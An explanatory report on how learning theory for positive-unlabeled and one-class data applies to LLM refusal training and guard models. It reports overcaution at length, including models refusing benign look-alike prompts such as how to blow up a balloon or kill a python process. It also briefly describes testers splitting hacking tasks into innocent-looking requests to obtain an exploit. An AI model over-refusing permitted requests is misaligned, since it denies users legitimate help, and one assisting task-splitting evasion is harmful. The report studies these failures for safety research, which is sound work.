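# What positive-unlabeled learning teaches about one-sided safety training data

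## What makes safety training data one-sided

Positive-unlabeled learning is a branch of machine learning that builds a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, from labeled examples of one class and a pool of unlabeled examples. One-class classification, a related method, uses only the labeled examples. Both suit problems in which examples of one class are easy to collect and examples of the other are not. For example, an engineer who monitors a helicopter gearbox has plenty of recordings of healthy running and hardly any of failures.

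Safety training for large language models often relies on data with the same imbalance. A developer writes a policy on what the model must refuse, then collects or generates prompts that violate each category of it. Nobody writes a comparable catalogue of what the model should answer, because that is nearly everything. The result is one-sided safety data, which covers the forbidden side of a rule in detail but has permitted examples that are few, far from the boundary of the rule, or unlabeled. Research in learning theory has established a good deal about what models can and cannot learn from such data.

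### Refusal training and guard models

Developers enforce a policy in two places, one of which is the model itself. The model first learns to predict text from a huge corpus (pretraining). Refusal fine-tuning then trains it further on prompts paired with target responses. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual recipe in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* as a large set of general instructions with ordinary answers, plus a small set of harmful prompts with polite refusals. Training raises the probability of each word of the target response, given the prompt and the words before it. A mixture with as little as 5% refusals can be enough for the model to respond safely to most harmful prompts.

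Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a sum of two losses:

L = α · (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on benign prompts with answers)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the benign term vanishes and the model trains on refusals alone.

The other place is a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or response is harmful. The one in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) is a small six-layer network that takes the main model's internal representation of the text as input. It is trained as an ordinary classifier, with harmful prompts labeled 1 and benign ones 0. When a guard flags something as harmful, the surrounding system blocks the request or sends it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a guard that sends biology requests to a less capable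 model.

Either system can fail by helping with a request that the policy forbids, which is harmful compliance, or by refusing one that the policy permits, which is over-refusal. Forbidden and permitted requests can be similar, as in the pair "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026). The photography question is a near-boundary benign prompt, meaning one that is permitted but resembles a forbidden request in topic or wording.

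Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models refused benign prompts and how often they gave unsafe output on harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two errors (r = −0.032). On a benchmark of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign ones and gave unsafe output on 0.30% of the harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B showed the opposite pattern (0.26% and 29.71%). Airavata did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%), and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both (0.80% and 0.16%). So you can infer very little about a model's safety from its refusal rate alone. These models were trained differently, however, and within a single training run the two errors do trade off. Lu and colleagues found that refusals of harmful prompts and refusals of harmless look-alikes rose together as safety training went on.

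### Boundaries and error rates

A classifier usually gives each request a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. The decision boundary is the line that separates the requests it acts on from the rest. For a language model, this is the refusal boundary, which separates the requests it refuses from those it answers. The boundary need not be sharp. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026), a paper on political persuasion, treats refusal as a probability that can spill over from the forbidden part of a topic into the permitted part.

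Three rates measure how well a boundary separates harmful requests from benign ones. Harmful requests are the positive class, so a false positive is a benign request that the system refuses.

- Recall is the share of harmful requests that the system refuses.
- Precision is the share of refused requests that really are harmful.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that the system refuses.

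Some papers reverse the labels used here. Kim and Kim count compliance as positive, so the recall of 0.40 they report for one Llama model means the model answered 40% of the benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. In this report's terms, its false-positive rate on those prompts is 60%.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests of three kinds.

| Kind of request | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
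| Openly harmful | 100 | 0 |
| Dangerous wording | 100 | 400 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 9,400 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

The class prior, π, is the share of harmful requests in the traffic, which here is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Five simple policies give very different rates on this traffic.

| What the system refuses | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | undefined | 0% |
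| Openly harmful requests only | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Those, and everything with dangerous wording | 100% | 33% | 4.1% |
| Openly harmful requests, plus 90 of the 100 harmful and 40 of the 400 benign requests with dangerous wording | 95% | 83% | 0.4% |
| Everything | 100% | 2% | 100% |

A guard that refuses nothing is correct 98% of the time, so plain accuracy is useless at a low class prior. A guard that refuses everything with dangerous wording has a false-positive rate of only 4.1%, even though it turns away all 400 benign users who used such words, because the rate also counts the 9,400 ordinary requests. Those ordinary requests also affect precision. If a guard is perfect on everything else but wrongly refuses 1% of them, the 94 false alarms lower its precision to 68%.

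A change in refusal rates can come from a shifted threshold or from a better ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) separate the two with signal detection theory in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. Let H be the share of unsafe requests refused and FA the share of safe requests refused, and let z convert a proportion into standard-normal units. Then discriminability is d′ = z(H) − z(FA), and the criterion, or threshold, is c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

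Across 13 models, the average criterion, or threshold for refusing, fell from 0.553 to 0.302 when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) stressed refusing instead of answering. It fell in every model. Discriminability varied greatly between models but hardly changed with the instructions. Figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 are consistent with a shifted threshold. With the consumer product's system prompt, harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and refusals of benign requests rose from 0% to 0.34%.

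If instructions mostly move the threshold, better separation has to come largely from training, where the data on permitted uses matters. In the biology case, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in detail, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Biology-related handovers to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no before-and-after figures for missed harm, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from better separation and how much from a looser threshold.

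### How the permitted side goes missing

In the simplest case, only harmful prompts have labels. A moderation team might have some confirmed violations, say fifty requests for help with fraud, and an unreviewed log of everything else that users typed. The log contains mostly legitimate requests and some unlabeled violations.

One-sidedness can also go unnoticed in preference data. Preference training gives the model two responses to the same prompt and rewards it for producing the kind that raters chose. Suppose every pair in a dataset concerns a harmful prompt, such as a request to forge a signature, and a refusal beats a set of instructions. If no pair shows an answer beating a refusal for a safe prompt, such as a request to design a signature, then refusal wins every comparison in which it appears, and "always refuse" fits the data perfectly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes an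 open model from Nvidia, uses pairs of both kinds to prevent this. For harmful prompts, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For safe prompts, the preferred response is an ordinary answer and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal made from a template.

One-sidedness is easiest to overlook in a dataset with thousands of benign prompts, all of them far from the forbidden topics. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Two of the models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the third refused about 75%. But the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones also passed 20%. Their example of such a prompt is "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program.

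Kim and Kim saw a stronger effect with a smaller mixture of 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples. Their Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of harmful prompts but fully answered only 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it declined and advised caution in handling balloons. A large volume of benign prompts does not solve this problem. In their work on refusal triggers, Xue and colleagues got less over-refusal with 248 closely matched benign prompts than with about 22,000 generic ones.

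Benign data that looks little like harmful data can also inflate test scores. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) raises false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of prompts, averaged over seven benign benchmarks that include school mathematics and code. Those benchmarks resemble the 9,400 ordinary requests in the example. A guard could score perfectly on them and still block all 400 benign requests with dangerous wording.

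What a learner can do depends on which labels it gets. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 50 of the 200 harmful requests. A one-class learner receives only those 50 and has to draw a region around them with no evidence of how far it should extend. A positive-unlabeled learner also receives the other 9,950 requests without labels, 150 of them harmful, and can use that mixture to estimate how the harmful class compares with the traffic as a whole. An ordinary two-class learner receives labels for both classes and looks for a boundary between them. Refusal training with Alpaca is formally ordinary two-class learning. But if its benign examples all come from the 9,400 ordinary requests and its harmful ones are openly harmful, every boundary between those two groups fits the data equally well. The 500 requests with dangerous wording lie in that gap, so the labels don't determine which side of the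 boundary they fall on.

### Where a language model departs from a classifier

The theory concerns programs that sort inputs into two classes. Language models don't fit this description neatly, which limits how directly the theory's results apply to them.

A classifier trained only on refusals would always refuse, but a language model learns to answer prompts during pretraining, and refusal training has to counteract that tendency. The strength of the tendency varies. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the untuned Olmo-3-7B already refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 5.5% of the safe ones. Changes to pretraining can also make a base model less likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections to the pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01%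 in a variant.

A model's tendency to answer gives benign requests some protection even where the data provides none, but it doesn't guarantee an answer. When Lu and colleagues trained their smallest model, the probability that it would refuse to "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases, even with 20,000 ordinary examples in the mixture.

A model can also answer in part. Anthropic describes a case in which its model declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details on making an injection safer. Researchers often sort such responses into just two categories, which loses much of the detail. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), for example, uses four grades from full refusal to full compliance but reduces them to "refused" and "complied" for its binary analysis.

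*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on dual-use requests, which have both a legitimate and a harmful reading. Outright refusals were extremely rare. Vague, high-level answers were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers and 19% for answers that first recast the request as a safer task. Even a correct label on the prompt is therefore not enough to tell whether the exchange does harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 509 of 6,000 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven.

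The wording of the target response also matters, and two-class theory doesn't account for it. Kim and Kim kept the prompts fixed and deleted the stock apology from each refusal, leaving only the explanation of what was wrong with the request. Llama-3.1-8B then fully answered 71% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 39%. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Some over-refusal evidently comes from the wording of the training responses, regardless of which prompts the dataset covers.

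The text of a prompt may also not show the user's intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) put a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material to OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned a binary refusal boundary. The model answered in full, but refused when they asked for the same information in a slightly more suspicious tone. Their alternative judges the response instead of the user. It multiplies the response's helpfulness score by its safety score, so a safe partial answer can still earn a reward.

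Some harmful projects contain no suspicious wording. Outside testers working for Anthropic split hacking tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions, they got a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

The 10,000-request example assumes that every request has a true label that a good enough reader could recover. Suppose instead that the 500 people behind the dangerous wording all type the same sentence. Then no amount of training data will separate the 100 harmful requests from the 400 legitimate ones. The system can either answer all 500 or refuse them all. Refusing is better only if one missed harmful request does more harm than four needless refusals. Anthropic made that judgment for biology when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic.

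## What forbidden examples alone can teach

A model that refuses every request fits a harmful-only dataset perfectly, because the dataset contains no requests the model should answer, such as one for a cake recipe. As Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) note in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, a rule that labels everything positive always agrees with positive examples. To avoid refusing everything, a learner needs other information, such as a restriction on the shape of the rule or some knowledge of ordinary traffic.

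Natarajan posed the problem formally in 1987. A true rule h* divides all requests into harmful and benign. The learner knows a class of candidate rules that includes h*. It receives n random examples of the harmful requests in the traffic, whose distribution is D*, and outputs a rule ĥ of its own. Its error is the share of all traffic, harmful and benign, on which the two rules disagree:

error = Pr[ĥ(x) ≠ h*(x)], for x from D*

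The class is learnable if, for any chosen ε and δ, some number of examples brings the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must work for any true rule and any traffic. Natarajan's version allowed no false positives, but later researchers relaxed that requirement.

### Rectangles and half-planes

Suppose each request has two scores from 0 to 10, one for how dangerous its topic is and one for how much practical detail it asks for. Each request is then a point on a plane. Suppose also that a policy forbids requests inside a rectangle on that plane, such as those with topic scores from 6 to 9 and detail scores from 4 to 8. A learner that isn't given these four limits can still draw the smallest rectangle that contains all its harmful examples. The true rectangle also contains those examples, so the learner's rectangle lies inside it. The learner therefore never refuses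 a benign request, and it misses harmful ones only in the margin between the two rectangles.

A short calculation bounds those misses. Mark off a strip inside each true edge that holds a share ε/4 of the harmful requests. If at least one example lands in each strip, the learner misses at most a share ε of them. The chance that n random examples all avoid a given strip is (1 − ε/4)^n, which is less than e^(−nε/4). There are four strips, so it is enough that

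n ≥ (4/ε) · ln(4/δ)

For a miss rate of 5% with 95% confidence, that comes to 351 harmful examples and no benign ones. The same argument works for an interval on a line, which needs only 148 because it has two ends instead of four edges.

Now suppose the policy forbids any request whose two scores add up to more than 10. The forbidden region is a half-plane, meaning everything on one side of a straight line, which in this case is slanted. Many neural classifiers end with a similar step, comparing a weighted sum of features with a threshold, but they use thousands of features instead of two. The learner is given that the boundary is a straight line, but not its position or slope. There is no smallest half-plane around a set of examples, because lines at many different angles can touch the set while keeping all of it on the forbidden side, and each line forbids a different set of other requests.

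The learner could refuse only requests that fall inside every candidate half-plane. The overlap of these half-planes is the convex hull of the examples, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. It contains no benign requests, but it can leave out almost all the harmful ones.

To see why, suppose 1,000 different prompts lie on a circle, so that a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999. The learner receives 50 harmful examples from the circle. Perhaps all 1,000 prompts are harmful and equally common, or perhaps one prompt the learner hasn't received is benign and makes up half of all traffic, while the other 999 are harmful. The 50 examples look the same in both cases. The learner may wrongly refuse half the traffic if it refuses the prompts it hasn't received, and it may help with at least 95% of the harmful requests if it answers them. Collecting more examples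 doesn't help, because the circle could hold a million prompts.

In general, a class of rules is learnable from positive examples alone exactly when the intersections of finitely many of its rules have a finite VC dimension, according to *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). An intersection is the region that several rules all forbid. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is by the largest number of points it can split into harmful and benign in every possible way. Two overlapping rectangles intersect in another rectangle, so intersecting them adds no flexibility, and the VC dimension stays at 4. Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3, but their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. A polygon can pick out any subset of the points on a circle, so the VC dimension of the intersections is infinite. Half-planes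 therefore can't be learned from positive examples alone, although they are easy in ordinary two-class learning, where only the flexibility of the original class matters.

Gereb-Graus and Shvaytser (1990) helped to establish this mostly negative picture in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) described the shortage more precisely in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*. They considered classes in which, as on the circle, a rule can exclude any single point from an arbitrarily large set while including the rest. For these classes, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε unlabeled examples, however many positive examples it has. A developer with such a class of rules can't make up for missing background data by writing more forbidden prompts.

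Tolerating a few false refusals helps in some cases. Natarajan conjectured that it would make no difference for a proper learner, one that has to output a rule from the candidate class. Ben-David and colleagues disproved this with a small example. The candidates are the sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i}, where i is any whole number from 3 up. A learner that receives plenty of 1s and 2s and nothing else can infer that the true set has a third member, but not which one. It can't output the cautious answer {1, 2}, which isn't a candidate, so it picks the third member at random from N possibilities. Each benign number then has at most a 1/N chance of being wrongly refused. Tolerating false refusals doesn't make half-planes learnable, even for a learner that may output any rule.

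Half-planes, and their higher-dimensional equivalents, can be learned from positive examples if the learner can also ask a modest number of questions. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) found an algorithm that does this in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, which returns to a model Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. In that model, the learner receives only positive examples but may ask whether any input of its choice is positive. In safety work, this would mean writing a borderline prompt and asking a policy expert whether the policy forbids it. Each "no" is a benign label, though, so the data would no longer be one-sided.

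### The background behind a one-class boundary

The circle argument allows any traffic, even traffic in which a single odd prompt accounts for half of the requests. Restricting the traffic can change the result. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that learns half-planes from positive examples alone when the whole population follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with an unknown center and spread. Roughly, if you know that the full population forms a bell curve, you can work out from a sample with one side cut off where the cut was made. User prompts follow no such formula, so a learner needs some other way to find out what the full population of prompts looks like.

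One-class methods can't avoid the distribution of the class they have no examples of, as Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) showed in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. Valiant had hoped to avoid the subject. When we describe elephants, he wrote, "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants." In the 2005 paper, the examples show normal operation, as with the helicopter gearbox. Here the learner's examples are harmful prompts, so they take the place of normal operation.

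A one-class method looks for the region where its examples are concentrated. Concentration is only meaningful relative to a background, so Steinwart and colleagues introduce a reference distribution μ. Let Q be the distribution of the harmful examples, and let h(x) be the density of Q relative to μ, which is how many times as common x is among the harmful examples as in the reference. Density level detection is the task of flagging every x for which h(x) is greater than a chosen level ρ.

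Steinwart and colleagues proved that it is the same problem as ordinary two-class classification. Label the harmful examples positive and give them a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ). Label samples from μ negative and give them the remaining weight, ρ/(1 + ρ). If f is a scoring function that flags x when f(x) > 0, its risk is

R(f) = [1/(1 + ρ)] · Q(f ≤ 0) + [ρ/(1 + ρ)] · μ(f > 0)

Q(f ≤ 0) is the share of harmful examples that f misses, and μ(f > 0) is the share of the reference that it flags. At any point x, the positive label has more than half the weight exactly when h(x) > ρ. So the best two-class rule flags the correct density region, and a sequence of rules approaches the lowest possible risk if and only if the regions they flag approach that region.

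Because of this equivalence, engineers can compare detectors using R(f), which is easy to estimate from a test set. The natural measure of a detector's error is the μ-probability of the region where its answer differs from the true one, but nobody can compute that without knowing the true region. The equivalence also justifies the old trick of inventing artificial negatives, as long as they come from the intended reference distribution and the weights match ρ.

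It also means that the background affects which requests get refused. In the example of 10,000 requests, half of the 200 harmful ones are openly harmful, and the other half share their dangerous wording with 400 benign ones. Suppose the learner can see only whether a request is openly harmful, dangerously worded or ordinary. If the reference is the traffic, h(x) equals the probability that x is harmful divided by the class prior π. Refusing whatever is more likely harmful than benign then means setting ρ = 1/(2π), which is 25 when π is 2%.

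We can now replace the traffic with a generic set of instructions in which dangerous wording and openly harmful requests are both 100 times rarer, keeping everything else the same.

| | Traffic as the reference | Generic instructions as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests in the reference | 1% | 0.01% |
| Requests with dangerous wording in the reference | 5% | 0.05% |
| Density h for dangerous wording | 10 | 1,000 |
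| Risk R if the learner refuses only openly harmful requests | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Risk R if it also refuses all dangerous wording | 0.058 | 0.0006 |

With traffic as the reference, the learner answers the 500 requests with dangerous wording. With generic instructions as the reference, it refuses them all, including the 400 benign ones, even with the same harmful examples and the same level ρ. Raising ρ above 1,000 would make it answer them, but to know that, the developer would need to know how much rarer dangerous wording is in the reference than in real traffic. If the reference contained no dangerous wording, refusing every such request would add nothing to the measured risk, whatever the level.

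Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular density estimates, including nearest-neighbor ones, implicitly use the uniform distribution as their reference. For prompts, that would mean a uniform spread over all the vectors an encoder can produce, most of which may correspond to nothing a person would type. Detectors that model safe text instead of harmful text also require a choice of reference distribution.

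Real traffic is the obvious reference. It contains unlabeled harmful requests, so positive-unlabeled methods correct the risk to account for them. But a developer may have no traffic yet, or only traffic from a different product.

### Learning with an imperfect reference

Lee and colleagues worked out in their 2025 paper how far the reference can depart from real traffic before learning breaks down. Their learner receives harmful examples from the true traffic D* and an unlabeled sample from a reference distribution D. It has more than forbidden examples to work with, but still no benign labels. The two distributions must satisfy a smoothness condition. For every set of requests S,

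D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q)

where σ is between 0 and 1 and q is at least 1. When q = 1, this means that no kind of request is more than 1/σ times as common in real traffic as in the reference. If σ is also 1, the two distributions are identical.

The condition allows the reference to contain extra material but not to have gaps. If half of the reference is real traffic and half is junk, every kind of request keeps at least half of its real share, so σ = 1/2 works no matter what the junk contains. But if the reference completely lacks something users send, no value of σ works.

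Under this condition, every class with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-planes. The number of examples that suffices, from each of the two sources, is

n = Õ((VC + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q))

where VC is the VC dimension of the class and the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

The obvious approach would be to label the reference sample benign and minimize the training error. This works when the reference matches the traffic and the examples have suitable weights, but it can fail when the two differ. Lee and colleagues give an example with a single score. Harmful examples are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the reference is spread evenly from −2 to 2. The learner knows that the policy forbids everything on one side of a threshold, but not which side. Two situations would produce exactly this data:

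- Traffic runs from −2 to 1, and everything from −1 up is harmful.
- Traffic runs from −1 to 2, and everything up to 1 is harmful.

Suppose the learner has 1,000 harmful examples and 2,000 reference points that it treats as benign. Flagging nothing gives 1,000 training errors. Flagging everything up to 1 catches all the harmful examples but also flags 1,500 reference points, which count as errors. A learner that minimizes training error will therefore flag nothing. With only 1,000 reference points, flagging everything up to 1 gives 750 errors, but so does flagging everything from −1 up. Whichever of these two rules the learner picks, it wrongly refuses a third of the traffic in one of the two situations.

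Lee and colleagues use pessimistic empirical risk minimization, which chooses, among the rules that flag every harmful example, the one that flags the fewest reference points. This prevents the learner from flagging nothing, but one run still leaves the tie between the two thresholds, so they repeat it. Suppose the first run flags everything up to 1. The algorithm discards the reference points above 1, which that rule did not flag, and runs again on the rest. Now the best choice is to flag everything from −1 up. The final rule flags only what every run flagged, the interval from −1 to 1, which is correct in both situations. No single threshold can produce this interval, so the learner must be able to output a rule from outside the original class.

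The general proof follows the same steps. The algorithm makes T = 1/(σε)^q runs, and each run clears no more reference points than the one before. No point is cleared twice, so the last run clears at most a fraction 1/T of the reference sample. That run could have chosen the true rule, which would have cleared every remaining benign point. The rule it chose cleared at least as many points, so the benign points that the learner still flags make up at most 1/T = (σε)^q of the sample. Under the smoothness condition, the learner therefore wrongly flags at most about ε of real traffic. It rarely misses harmful requests because every run must flag all the harmful examples.

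When the unlabeled sample comes from the real traffic, one run is enough. Mansouri and Ben-David show that it succeeds with a number of examples of each kind roughly proportional to VC/ε.

A developer also doesn't need to know which reference set on a short list satisfies the condition. Lee and colleagues prove that it is enough for one of them to do so. The learner runs the procedure on each set and refuses only the requests that every resulting rule flags. A poor reference set can't add false refusals, because the learner never refuses a request that the good set's rule allows.

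### Smoothness as a measure of coverage

The proof needs the smoothness condition only for benign requests that the learner wrongly flags, so the condition can serve as a definition of benign coverage. Each kind of permitted request that users send must also appear in the reference sample, and σ measures the worst shortfall. A sample can match 95% of traffic almost perfectly and still have a tiny σ because of the other 5%, a problem that an average would hide.

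Dangerous wording makes up 5% of the traffic in the running example and 0.05% of the generic reference. With q = 1, the condition requires 0.05 ≤ 0.0005/σ, so σ can be at most 0.01. The bound grows with 1/σ², so it is at least 10,000 times as large as with a perfect reference.

| Dangerous wording in the reference | Largest possible σ | Growth of the bound, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | none |
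| 0.5% | 0.1 | 100-fold |
| 0.05% | 0.01 | 10,000-fold |
| 0% | none | no guarantee |

Collecting more generic instructions doesn't change the table, because the share of dangerous wording stays the same, but changing the mixture helps. If a developer replaces a tenth of the reference with a random sample of real traffic, σ is at least 0.1 whatever the other nine-tenths contain, and the factor falls from 10,000 to 100 or less. Xue and colleagues' finding that closely matched benign prompts work better than generic ones is consistent with this, although they trained on labeled benign prompts with an average loss, a setup this theorem doesn't cover.

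The 10,000-fold figure is an upper bound on what a learner could need. The theorem guarantees that this many examples suffice for any class of the given VC dimension and any traffic that meets the condition, but a particular model on particular traffic may need far fewer. Even in theory, the best possible bound for q = 1 is unknown. Lee and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² is enough, while the known lower bound is proportional to 1/ε.

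The choice of q also changes the figure, even with identical data. With q = 2, the same gap in dangerous wording allows σ to be as high as 0.45, and the penalty for that gap drops from 10,000-fold to 25-fold. But the bound grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so switching to q = 2 makes it smaller at ε = 0.1 and larger at ε = 0.01.

The error ε also counts every request equally, so it has the same weakness as plain accuracy when the class prior is low. In the running example, a model that answers every request has an error of only 2%. A useful guarantee for this traffic would therefore need an ε well below 0.02, and the number of examples in the bound rises steeply as ε shrinks.

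## Learning only from permitted prompts

A developer can also collect examples of permitted prompts and flag whatever looks unlike them. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that this removes the need for a list of harms. An attacker needs only one new kind of prompt to get past a guard that learns from known attacks, and the defender has to keep adding past attacks to a catalogue. A guard that models safe use doesn't rely on assumptions about what an attack looks like, so it might catch attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

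The argument from typicality has three premises:

- Harmful prompts are atypical, meaning that they fall outside the region where safe prompts concentrate.
- A finite sample of safe prompts is enough to map that region.
- The benign prompts that users send after deployment resemble the sample.

Suppose a nurse asks, "What dose of morphine would be lethal for a 60 kg patient?" The policy permits this question. Now suppose a fraudster writes, "Please write a short, friendly email inviting our customers to confirm their account details on the new page."

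The fraud request is harmful but typical. It has the topic and tone of ordinary office work, so it resembles thousands of legitimate requests for business emails. It is harmful because the page is fake, which the text doesn't mention. Typicality is more promising against jailbreaks, which get around a model's training with odd framing, such as encoded instructions or elaborate role-play. Tint's *PROOD* notes that detectors of unusual prompts often struggle with prompts that only look benign, and proposes examining the model's response along with the prompt. That may not help here, since the response would also be a polite email.

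The nurse's question is benign, but the sample may contain nothing like it. If such questions make up one in 1,000 safe prompts, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing them entirely. A sample of 40,000 would contain about 40, but only if it came from the traffic the guard will screen. On a hospital's own system, questions like hers might be a tenth of all traffic, and a guard built from general instructions could flag most of them. Here too, the boundary depends on the reference distribution. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes the same weakness in jailbreak detectors more broadly. Aggressively tuned detectors flag harmless prompts, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for.

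Ganguly and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on its training data, and that guards trained on harmful examples also fail when the data shifts. Their reply is fair, but it weakens the claim that nobody needs a list of harms. Someone still has to decide whether questions about lethal doses belong in the safe sample, and that decision requires a policy on what is harmful.

### From a prompt to a score

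T3, the system in *Trust The Typical*, starts with about 40,000 prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions and conversations. The paper's appendix adds a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf conversations. Three text encoders, networks that place texts with similar meanings close together, each turn every prompt into a vector. T3 scales each vector to length 1, so only its direction matters.

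Ganguly and colleagues expect safe prompts to concentrate in a thin shell because, in a space with about 1,000 dimensions, nearly all random points around a center lie at a similar distance from it. They found this pattern in 10,000 Alpaca prompts. But a large set of harmful prompts would probably form a shell too, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the two sets are separate.

T3 next compares new prompts with the reference prompts. It draws a ball around each reference prompt, just large enough to reach the k-th nearest of the other reference prompts. It draws a ball around each new prompt in the same way, using the other new prompts. T3 then computes four measures from these balls, and low values mean that a prompt is atypical.

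| Measure | Value for a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if any reference prompt lies inside the new prompt's own ball, otherwise 0 |

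Precision and recall have different meanings here from the error rates of the same names.

Three encoders and four measures give 12 numbers for each prompt. T3 learns which values are normal by splitting the reference set in half and measuring one half against the other. It then fits one of two models to the results, without using any harmful examples. A Gaussian mixture represents the results as a combination of bell-shaped clusters and gives unusual values a low probability. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the safe examples, and the developer chooses roughly what fraction to leave outside it.

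Ganguly and colleagues prove that the measures can detect a difference between two populations of prompts. For example, let α be the share of harmful prompts that fall outside the region that safe prompts occupy. As the reference set grows, the average precision of harmful prompts approaches 1 − α, while that of safe prompts approaches 1. If α is 30%, these averages approach 0.7 and 1. But the other 70% of harmful prompts, which might include the fraud request, have a precision of 1, just like safe prompts. The proof concerns averages, so it doesn't guarantee that the guard will classify a particular prompt correctly.

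### AUROC and FPR@95

The paper's main metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots, for each threshold, the share of harmful prompts a guard catches against the share of safe prompts it wrongly flags. The area equals the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher atypicality score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

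According to the paper, FPR@95 is the false-positive rate (the share of safe prompts that the guard flags) at the threshold where the guard catches 95% of harmful prompts.

The published figures seem to follow the opposite convention. One test used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and its FPR@95 was 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46. No whole number out of 250 gives that percentage. T3's figures on the OR-Bench benchmark likewise correspond to whole numbers out of its 600 harmful prompts, but not out of its 1,500 safe ones. So FPR@95 here is probably the share of harmful prompts that get through when the guard lets 95% of safe prompts pass.

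A lower FPR@95 is better under both definitions, but the same value implies different error rates. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful, a guard with an FPR@95 of 2% under the stated definition catches 190 harmful requests and wrongly flags 196 benign ones. Under the definition that fits the figures, it catches 196 and wrongly flags 490, so only 29% of the requests it flags are harmful.

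### Strong and weak results

T3's results vary widely between benchmarks. The ranges below cover its two versions, and DuoGuard is a conventional guard model included for comparison.

| Benchmark | Prompts that count as harmful | T3 AUROC | T3 FPR@95 | DuoGuard AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 0.99 | 2.0–2.5% | 0.83 |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful instructions | 0.96–0.97 | 16–17% | 0.82 |
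| OR-Bench | Toxic requests | 0.91–0.93 | 22–25% | 0.93 |
| WildGuardMix (test set) | Harmful or jailbreak-style prompts | 0.86–0.89 | 37–38% | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | Harmful questions | 0.61–0.73 | 78–88% | 0.85 |
| XSTest | Short questions near the refusal boundary | 0.58–0.68 | 81–88% | 0.84 |

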